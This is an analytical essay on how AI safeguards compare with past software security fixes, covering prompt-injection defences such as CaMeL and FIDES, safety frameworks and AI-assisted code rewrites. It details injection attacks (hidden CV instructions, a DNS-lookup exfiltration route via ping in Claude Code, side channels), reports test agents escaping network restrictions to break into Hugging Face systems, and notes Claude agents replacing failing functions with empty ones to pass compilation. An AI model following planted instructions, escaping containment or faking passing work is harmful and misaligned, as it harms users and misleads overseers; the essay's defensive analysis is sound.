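A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On Amodei's account, companies will copy good practices from their rivals, but most had left many uncopied. They had the most room to improve in governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, which requires no new technology. Many frameworks were recent, though, so the companies may still catch up.

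Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured the risk of their own models relative to their competitors' models. If one company releases a dangerous model without a safeguard, another can argue that its own model adds little danger. Standards may then fall across the industry without any company openly breaking a promise.

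Outsiders would find it hard to check a provider's safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal enough. They want independent auditors to see confidential records, as financial auditors do. But a provider changes its systems so often that an audit could become misleading within days or weeks. A provider that can install a filter for everyone in a day can weaken or remove it just as quickly, and customers may not notice. By contrast, if someone replaces a parameterised query with a faulty one, the program's owner can find the change in the source code.

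### Competition and the release hold of November 2026

Anthropic, which scored highest in SaferAI's study, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision nine months later when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A company that pauses alone can lose customers and staff to rivals that don't, so such commitments become harder to keep as competition grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei himself warned of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives.

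On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers fell short of what Anthropic thought more capable models needed (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), and that the company had already delayed some launches as a result. He separately announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay 2026) reports that the training delay was not a response to any particular incident.

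The release hold is good evidence that a provider will sometimes delay a launch for a safeguard, which is nearly the opposite of the ship-first attitude Anderson described. If a company releases a model only once the filter is ready, the model's users have the protection from the start.

It also fits the pattern of slow invention and quick deployment. Anthropic had a cheap filter in January 2026 and could install it wherever it liked, but by November it had decided its filters weren't good enough for more capable models. AI providers may have to keep improving a filter for as long as they keep improving their models, whereas a database maker could add parameterised queries once and leave them largely alone.

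But the hold is voluntary and applies only to one company's new models. It doesn't change the models people already use, and competitors can keep releasing theirs. Anthropic could also end the hold whenever it judged its classifiers ready.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November after raising a record $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's essay came out. As with TJX, a single share price movement is weak evidence, because investors may have welcomed other news or expected the delay to cost very little. Still, managers who believe that investors will tolerate a delay have less reason to fear the next one.

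### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Governments have begun to give companies' safety frameworks some legal force. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance with the EU's rules for the most capable models by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it's still unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's stock market launch raised 81,000 times the maximum fine, so the fine alone is unlikely to change such a company's decisions, but the publicity might.

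The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have more power over these companies. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents about incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safeguard that it doesn't run, the agency could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive, even if nobody required the company to make that claim.

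This kind of pressure could make companies keep their promises, but it could also make them promise less, because a lawyer who reads a framework with the FTC in mind will prefer "may consider" to "will". Laws that require specific safeguards would avoid this problem, and Amodei has asked for some, including mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, which his party won in November.

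## The view that the comparison fails because AI has no complete fix

Anthropic's filters need constant improvement, unlike a parameterised query. If AI has no such complete fix, the history of software bugs may be a poor guide to AI safeguards, because that history is mostly about people being slow to adopt existing fixes.

David C takes this view of prompt injection. In his December 2025 article, he calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because engineers who know how to fix SQL injection may expect to fix prompt injection the same way.

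### Commands, data and the next token

A database engine carries out commands but only stores or compares data. Parameterised queries work because of this difference. David C gives a second example from hardware, where some ARM processors can tag areas of memory and limit how programs use them.

A language model only predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the sequence of tokens before it. The recruiter's instruction and the one hidden in the applicant's CV are tokens in the same sequence, and both can change the prediction. A developer can train the model to favour the recruiter's instruction, put markers around the CV or run a detector on it first. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly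 as SQL injection.

The argument has a gap, because next-token prediction doesn't rule out a model learning to ignore instructions in marked text so reliably that no attacker could find an exception. But nobody knows how to verify such a model against every possible text, whereas Google's compiler can reject every unsafe query. Most published defences that train the model or try to detect hostile text have failed against attackers who adapted to them, which also supports David C's view.

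A defence that nearly always works may not be enough. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security. (Simon Willison, a programmer, gave prompt injection its name in 2022.) Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 of them:

```
chance that at least one succeeds = 1 - 0.99^100 = 63%
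```

This assumes the attempts are independent. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better, and one who kept sending the same text might do worse.

### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a different old problem, the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a program into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, an applicant who can't send interview invitations from a recruiter's account might trick the recruiter's AI assistant into sending one. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he doubts that any check can remove its confusion.

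He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use, and to consider what would happen then. Ordinary code should limit those tools, because an attacker can't override it with written instructions. Marking which text comes from outside can make attacks harder, but a list of forbidden phrases won't help much, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He warns buyers about products that promise to "stop" prompt injection. Attackers will probably need several tries, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice an attack early.

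David C says that if the remaining risk is still too high, the job may not suit a language model. Website owners never had to give up their databases because of SQL injection, since they could fix their queries instead.

### CaMeL's trusted plan

All of this concerns what happens inside the model. David C himself recommends research that puts the boundary outside it. The best-known example is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. One of them was Kern, whose work at Google had made unsafe database queries fail to compile.

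Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. A planning model sees this request but not the email. It writes a short program, shown here in simplified form:

```
message = read_last_email()
address = reader_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to = address, text = "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs the plan line by line. On the second line, it calls another model to read the email. This reader model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction may mislead the reader model, but it never reaches the planning model, and no line of the plan forwards anything.

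Willison proposed a two-model design in 2023, but the CaMeL paper showed that an attacker could still get the reader model to return the wrong address. If the user asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document, the attacker would receive it.

To solve this problem, CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to trusted addresses. It can then block the message or ask the user to approve the address.

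This is very close to a parameterised query, because the planning model sets the structure of the task before any outside text arrives, and that text can only supply values.

### What CaMeL costs and what it guarantees

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

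CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Providers usually charge by the token, so an agent that cost $100,000 a year to run would cost more than $270,000 with CaMeL. Anthropic's newer classifiers are far cheaper to run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop in completed tasks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

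In return, the design offers a mathematical guarantee, which no filter can. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) applies a noninterference theorem to a planner of this kind. Noninterference means that changes to untrusted input cannot affect the outputs that a policy protects. In the paper's example, the policy protects the subject and body of an email, so no hidden instruction can alter either.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only if the reader model doesn't control which steps the program takes. But if a user asks for an email to be read and any meeting it proposes to be added to a calendar, the next step has to depend on a stranger's text. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, and the usual answer is to ask the user for approval. Parameterised queries have a similar but much smaller gap, since a parameter can't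 supply the name of a column to sort by.

CaMeL isn't designed to stop an attacker from making a summary misleading, because a summary is text, not an action. It also has side channels, which leak information indirectly. For example, an attacker may be able to make the program fail only if a private file contains a certain word, and then learn whether the word is there from whether the later steps ran. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, although a phishing message could persuade an employee to paste in an attacker's instructions.

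### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's kind of language model. They ask instead which useful agents people can build safely now. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part:

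| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | An attacker can change the content of a message the plan already sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a simple answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can get their own document misjudged |
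| Dual model | A planner handles outside text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | An attacker can supply a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | An attacker can still affect the content of planned messages |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The model can't refer back to the user's wording |

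Context minimisation protects a company from customers who try to manipulate its chatbot. If someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model replies.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications. For one of them, a CV screener, they suggest the map-reduce and dual-model patterns. With map-reduce, a model could read each CV separately and return only a number, and ordinary code could sort the numbers. An applicant who hid an instruction in a CV might still get a perfect score, but couldn't lower anyone else's score or send an invitation. The recruiter could no longer ask one model to read all the CVs together and discuss them.

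### Old access rules and a warning about tests

The ideas behind these designs are about fifty years old. Narisetty and colleagues compare seven systems that put enforcement outside the model, including CaMeL, and trace them to classical access control. One source is James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, which also described the buffer overflow. It called for a "reference monitor", a checkpoint that every request must pass, that attackers can't tamper with, and that is small enough to verify. Another is Biba's 1977 rule that a program that reads untrustworthy data becomes less trustworthy itself and can no longer change anything more important. David C's advice about a model's privileges applies almost the same rule.

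Narisetty and colleagues warn, however, that researchers have tested these systems mainly on fixed sets of attacks chosen before the defence existed. Training and detection methods had also looked excellent on such tests. In the abstract, they write that "every one" of the systems was tested this way, but they mention exceptions in the main text. Progent's developers had attacked their own system, which checks each tool call against rules, and other researchers had tried Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks.

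The team then ran its own test of Progent with a small open-weight model. A language model writes Progent's rules, so the team disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% |
| Progent, disguised attack | 2.6% |

Progent still protected the agent, but the test was easy. The disguise may have made the instruction so mild that the agent was no longer very likely to follow it, and the team didn't try the strongest automated attacks. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer tasks under the standard attack (27.1%, down from 45.2%) and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, though they are open about these limits.

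*INFUSE* (October 2026) had less encouraging results. It adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that type commands into a computer, and tested them with five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, but a defence inside the model did. The researchers did not rebuild all of CaMeL, and they limit the finding to their own versions. Still, it shows that a company can add a defence described as "CaMeL-style" and get very little protection from it.

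### Why general agents are hard to enclose

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for boundaries outside the model but explains why they are hard to build. An Android app can ask for a fixed list of permissions because its developer knows what the app does. An agent gets a new task with every request, so someone or something must set its permissions each time. If a language model sets them, the boundary again depends on a language model.

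Labeling untrusted data is also difficult. When a model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced the paragraph. The system has to treat all ten as influences, so it soon labels almost everything untrusted.

A boundary must also cover every route. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Before contacting a computer, `ping` looks up its name on the internet. An attacker's hidden instruction could therefore make the agent leak a secret by putting it in the name to be looked up.

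Some people object that a capable enough model will escape any enclosure. They can point to OpenAI's internal tests, run with some safeguards off, in which agents used a shared service for downloading software to get around their network restrictions and then broke into systems at Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that nobody had properly closed this route, so the incident doesn't prove that containment can't work. The reply is fair, but people could make it after any escape. It would be more convincing if engineers could show in advance that they had closed every route.

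### Memory errors as a closer parallel

David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, among the problems that properly separating data from instructions can solve, while Williams-King and colleagues group them with prompt injection. They argue that with both buffer overflows and prompt injection, attackers can send any valid input and use it to build complicated attacks, so defenders can't win by responding to one attack at a time. Decades of research on protecting C and C++ programs produced no defence that held up once attackers studied it closely. The lasting solutions were to prove mathematically that the code was correct or to write it in a memory-safe language.

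Williams-King and colleagues see the same pattern in attacks on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make a model mistake one object for another. About 9,000 papers on the subject have produced no satisfactory long-term defence. Williams-King's group predicts that attacks on language models will keep succeeding too, until developers build the separation in from the start instead of adding safety after the main training.

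Memory safety seems a better parallel than SQL injection for estimating the delay. Programmers had bounds checks decades before Rust made memory safety practical for operating systems like Android, and AI may be at a similar stage. CaMeL already suits an email assistant whose steps a planner can predict, but not an agent that must explore unfamiliar websites. If AI is at that stage, narrow agents could get a security boundary soon, while general ones would still need a design that doesn't exist yet.

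The parallel is imperfect because the known boundaries for AI agents rule out some useful work, whereas a program in Rust can do nearly everything that a program in C can. Customers therefore have a stronger reason to refuse these boundaries than to refuse Rust.

### What the big products use

Sophos, a security company, reported that CaMeL had no implementation ready for commercial use and that none of the mainstream agent programs, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted designs of this kind. Microsoft has since come closest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft designed FIDES, which labels data and checks the labels before each action. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May 2026 that FIDES was available in the company's toolkit for building agents.

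Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how the labels combine. Alex's assistant reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see, with early sales figures, and another from Marco that only Alex and Marco may see. Anything the assistant writes after reading both may go only to people who could read both:

```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

The assistant therefore can't send Marco a reply without Alex's approval. This requirement prevents honest mistakes as well as attacks, which may help Microsoft sell the feature to customers who have never heard of prompt injection.

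But FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If they forget to label a data source, the system treats its contents as trusted and public. PHP's manual output encoding has the same weakness. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse the FIDES default. It has added FIDES to GitHub's command-line coding assistant, but users must switch on a hidden setting and the protection covers only some tools. With Microsoft's general gateway for other tools, someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes on the labels and choose a policy.

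Google has used only part of CaMeL, its own researchers' idea. In Chrome, the model that plans an agent's actions reads web pages directly, so a page can mislead it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which sees a description of each proposed action but not the page itself, and can veto the action. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired this design, and Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. A page can't give the critic instructions directly, but the critic is still a model making a judgement, so it offers no guarantee.

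Chrome also limits which websites an agent can use for a task. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the second group. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the limits affect people's tasks. A browser agent often has to read a page before it can choose what to click, which is probably why Google didn't use CaMeL's fixed plan.

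Microsoft packaged FIDES less than four years after prompt injection got its name, which is fast compared with the response to SQL injection. But no major product in these examples has made a full boundary of this kind the default, and whether a protection is the default has often determined whether ordinary programmers get it.

### Which safeguards resemble parameterised queries

A safeguard that makes a harmful event impossible, whatever an attacker writes, resembles a parameterised query, while one that depends on a model judging the text correctly resembles a filter.

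| Safeguard | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model files that hold only numbers | Parameterised query | The file contains nothing to run |
| Withholding a tool | Parameterised query | No wording can trigger an action the system can't take |
| A plan fixed before reading | Parameterised query, for predictable tasks | Outside text can't add a step |
| Labels checked before each action | Parameterised query, if the labels and policies are right | Ordinary code makes the decision |
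| Training a model to rank instructions | Filter | The model may still misjudge a message |
| Classifiers for weapons questions | Filter | A new wording may get through |
| Chrome's critic | Filter | A model decides whether to allow the action |

Approval prompts fit neither group well. Ordinary code can force the agent to stop and ask, but the protection then depends on a person who may be tired of approving requests.

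David C's objection is strongest for safeguards against misuse. When someone asks a model for help with a weapon, the danger comes from the user's own request, so separating trusted instructions from untrusted data doesn't help. Putting a boundary around the model's tools doesn't help either, because the harm is in the text of the answer. No known rule separates every harmful answer from every harmless one.

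The comparison with software holds much better for agents that act on strangers' text. A provider can deploy a trained defence to its customers within months, but each deployer has to decide which of its tools may act on what a stranger wrote. The safeguards most like parameterised queries will therefore probably spread as those did, slowly at first and one product at a time, unless the companies that make agent toolkits turn them on by default.

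## Whether AI tools will make fixes spread faster

The forecasts so far assume that people implement the fixes, but AI agents can now do much of that work. Companies often kept unsafe code because replacing it would have cost more than they expected to gain. If agents lower that cost enough, both fixes for old bugs and new AI safeguards could spread faster than the record suggests.

### Bun's move to Rust in 11 days

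Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its makers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator lists some of the bugs his team had recently fixed, many of which involve using memory after the program had freed it. The team was already fuzzing Bun continuously and checking every change for memory errors, but the bugs kept appearing.

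Sumner thinks a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for new features or security fixes. He says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, which took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and gave him a model that it had not yet released. He therefore has a reason to present the project favorably, though he also describes what went wrong in some detail.

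Sumner began with a three-hour conversation with Claude about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and that conversation became a written guide. Agents then worked out when each piece of data should be freed. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. When Sumner asked for every part to compile, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

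The tests made this possible. Bun's test suite is in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so the same tests could run on both. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner didn't skip or delete any tests, and he merged the new code only when the whole suite passed on all six platforms. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), which the team has since fixed. It also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

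One regression shows what the change of language achieved. Claude copied an existing mistake from the Zig code and set a limit too low, which made the mistake much easier to trigger. The Rust program stopped with an error instead of writing past the end of an array. Zig could have made the same check, but Sumner's team had turned bounds checks on only in the Windows version of the old Bun. They had left them off for macOS and Linux, the opposite of what Hoare's customers chose in the 1960s.

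Rust's guarantee doesn't fully cover Bun, because Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks. In one case, Claude wrote code that passed memory to a C library and then released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled, but a copy of Claude reviewing it caught the error.

### GitHub's 800,000 lines

GitHub took about 14.5 weeks to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate that it took about $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time. He thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

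Sumner replaced everything at once, but Toub's team moved GitHub's Copilot runtime to Rust one component at a time while shipping 135 releases. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes automated testing and human review across 128 sets of changes, though Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that nobody read all the new code. GitHub's approach is probably easier for other companies to copy, since a team can stop halfway and still have a working product.

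GitHub's rewrite provides good evidence about cost but very little about memory safety, because the old version was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. The team wanted a faster program that it could embed in software written in six languages, and any security benefit was incidental.

Speed also removes an old trap. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 months or more, because colleagues keep adding features to the old program and those have to move too:

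```
months needed = lines to move / (lines moved per month - lines added per month)

by hand:      540,000 / (60,000 - 30,000)    = 18 months
with agents:  540,000 / (1,500,000 - 30,000) = 0.37 months, or 11 days
```

The manual rates are invented, but the agents' rate is close to Bun's. Without the new features, the team working by hand would have finished in nine months. The agents work so fast that the new features barely delay them.

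Bun's translation cost about 31 cents a line. At that price, a company could translate a million lines of five-year-old C for about $310,000. If the code had 1,000 memory errors when it was new, about 135 would remain on Google's decay curve, so the company would pay roughly $2,300 to remove each one. That's cheap compared with the cost of a serious breach. But the estimate leaves out staff time and any tests the company would have to write first, and C may be harder to translate than Zig.

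### Security methods that were too much work

In *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026), six security researchers argue that the same change could revive many other defences. They give five reasons why good security ideas went unused: the work took too many hours, had to happen faster than people could manage, needed rare experts, had to be redone for every system, or was too complex. They also suggest how agents could help with each of 16 methods.

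Translating C into a memory-safe language has three of these problems. It takes a lot of labour, few people know both languages well enough, and every program needs its own solution. Older automatic translators didn't help much because their Rust was full of unsafe constructs that kept the original dangers. Ciocarlie and colleagues think agents could write proper Rust under expert supervision, and Bun's 4% suggests they can get fairly close.

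Some of their other examples are closer to AI safeguards. Linux has long had tools that restrict what each program can do, but the standard policies are often too loose or too complicated to adapt, and many administrators switch them off. An agent could watch a program run and write a policy that fits it. An agent could also remove code a program never uses. On a typical Linux desktop, programs use only about 5% of the standard C library on average, and attackers can exploit the rest.

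The paper makes an argument but reports no measurements of its own. It acknowledges that agents' output varies and needs checking, and that an agent with broad privileges is itself a security risk. It also notes that an attack is hard to write but easy to check, since it either works or doesn't, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. That helps attackers at least as much as defenders. A defender who writes a policy has to know that it blocks every attack and doesn't break anything useful, which no single test can establish.

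### Programs without Bun's tests

A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", as part of an ambition to eliminate the company's C and C++ by 2030. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line program in months, and warns that board members in government and finance may want to believe it.

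Sumner's rate works out at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so that speed is now plausible. The objection is much stronger for programs that nobody can test properly. Sumner had created Bun, knew the code well and had over a million checks to run. A bank with a forty-year-old payment system may have few tests, and the people who wrote the system may have retired. Engineer's Codex says rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as the specification, but concedes that agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. Other systems may depend on an undocumented quirk in the bank's old program.

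A rewrite also makes all the code new. Old code is safer per line partly because people have had years to find its mistakes, and a translation can introduce new ones that Rust doesn't prevent. Bun's 128 fixes far outweighed its 19 regressions, but a control system for a particle accelerator or a power station might not be able to tolerate that many regressions.

Even Bun's new code took longer to reach users than it took to write. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Anthropic's Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code when Bun's latest public release was still the one from 12 May. On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, other users could get the Rust version only by choosing a preview. Waiting and checking, though sensible, already made up most of the delay.

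### The queries that AI tools write

Agents write new software as well as translating old programs, and coding models learn largely from public code. Most of the PHP files with SQL that Momeni and colleagues examined built SQL commands by joining pieces of text, so a model that reproduced the most common pattern would write unsafe queries that way.

The best place to look for the effect is software first written after AI coding tools became common. MCP servers, the connectors for AI models, have existed only since November 2024, yet SQL injection was the most common of the flaws that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed in them. SQL injection therefore still appeared in new code even though any programmer could ask an AI tool for the safe version. Oliveira and Fiser's count doesn't separate faulty queries written by people from those written by models, so it doesn't show how often current models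 make this mistake.

The errors in Bun's translation were of a different kind, mostly places where code that looks the same does different things in Zig and Rust. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`, whereas Rust removes everything inside a `debug_assert!` from the release build. Claude put a necessary step inside a `debug_assert!`, so the feature worked in testing builds but broke in the release build. A course on secure coding wouldn't have prevented this, and the compiler didn't catch it.

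AI tools could, however, help the fix for SQL injection spread faster. When people copied code from tutorials, thousands of authors each had to correct their own examples. If most programmers get their queries from a few AI models, each provider could train its model to write parameterised queries unless the user insists otherwise. Even programmers who had never heard of the attack would then get the safe version by default. Providers can also check this automatically, because code either inserts user input directly into the query text or doesn't. The protection would still be weaker than Google's compiler check, since a model may occasionally write an unsafe query and a compiler without that check will accept it.

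### The PHP patches of October 2026

AI can also make the problem worse by finding bugs faster than people can install the fixes. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google.

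News of the flaws leaked early. Attackers can compare the old code with a published fix to see what was wrong, and many people feared that attackers with AI would do this before website owners had updated. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

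That is a better outcome than many expected, but five days is a short time, and the absence of reports doesn't show how many sites had installed the fix. The BBC has staff who can restrict a website at short notice, while the owner of a small shop may not know which version of PHP their site runs.

A simple calculation shows why faster discovery can leave people more exposed:

```
published flaws still open on a typical copy
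    = fixes published per month × months before the owner installs them
```

As an invented example, suppose a supplier publishes 15 fixes a month and its customers take two months to install each one. A typical copy of the software then has 30 publicly known flaws. If AI raises the number of fixes to 40 a month and customers still take two months, a typical copy has 80. To get back to 30, customers would have to install each fix within about three weeks. Finding the flaws helps in the long run, since they already existed and attackers might have found some of them anyway. But publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and they can exploit it before slow customers install the fix.

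AI can speed up repairs too. Bun now constantly fuzzes its parsers, the parts that read files and code. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude writes a test that reproduces it and proposes a fix, which a person then reviews. After 100 billion test runs, Claude had proposed about 15 fixes, a number a small team can easily handle. Software vendors in general show little sign yet of a similar gain. In the Zero Day Initiative's records, the typical time to a fix was still just under the deadline in 2026, and better tools alone won't do much for vendors who work to a deadline.

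A complete fix avoids this race for a whole class of bugs. Once a program is written in safe Rust, nobody has to publish or install patches for buffer overflows in that code. AI is therefore likely to help more where companies use it to remove a class of bugs than where they use it only to find more bugs in that class.

### A faster switch to new cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are thought to be too hard to solve. Computers rely on them to agree on secret keys and to check that websites are genuine. Cryptographers have long known that a large enough quantum computer could solve the most widely used of these problems, so in 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Most organisations had little reason to hurry to adopt them, because nobody had a quantum computer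 large enough to solve the old problems.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems to those standards "several years out", but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for their most critical systems.

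If the companies succeed, they will have adopted the new standards within about three years of publication. They had learned that the danger was closer than they thought and that other laboratories might soon find the same weaknesses, while the standards had become no simpler or easier to install. This is stronger evidence that incentives matter than the American software pledge, which hardly changed anyone's incentives.

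The threat was credible because, unlike many security warnings, it concerned the companies' own systems and their own researchers had found it. Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

The announcement is still a plan, and it comes from two rich companies that know exactly what they found. Other organisations have to act on much less information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices of 2 December that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement it issued with two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. An organisation that reads only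 the joint statement may keep its old timetable.

Some users also can't switch on their own. Bitcoin uses mathematics based on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies haven't said whether their findings affect it. If Bitcoin has to change, thousands of independent participants will have to adopt compatible software, and no chief executive can order them to. One company could therefore make a change within months, while Bitcoin's participants could argue for years over the same news.

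### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), offer a general account of such differences. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

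Bun fits the second claim very well, because its tests could check nearly every step, but it fits the first less well. Sumner's organisation was much the same in May 2026 as a few months earlier, but a model could now do the work. He had expected the experiment to fail. When a year's work for three engineers becomes 11 days for one, that engineer can try it without first persuading anyone to stop everything else. Greater capability can therefore remove the need for some organisational decisions.

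But Bun's organisation was unusually favourable. The person who ran the experiment could also approve the result, and his employer both made the model and was the first big user of the new version. A hospital that wanted to use AI to replace its records system would have to involve suppliers, regulators and staff, and few of them would move faster because the code took less work to write.

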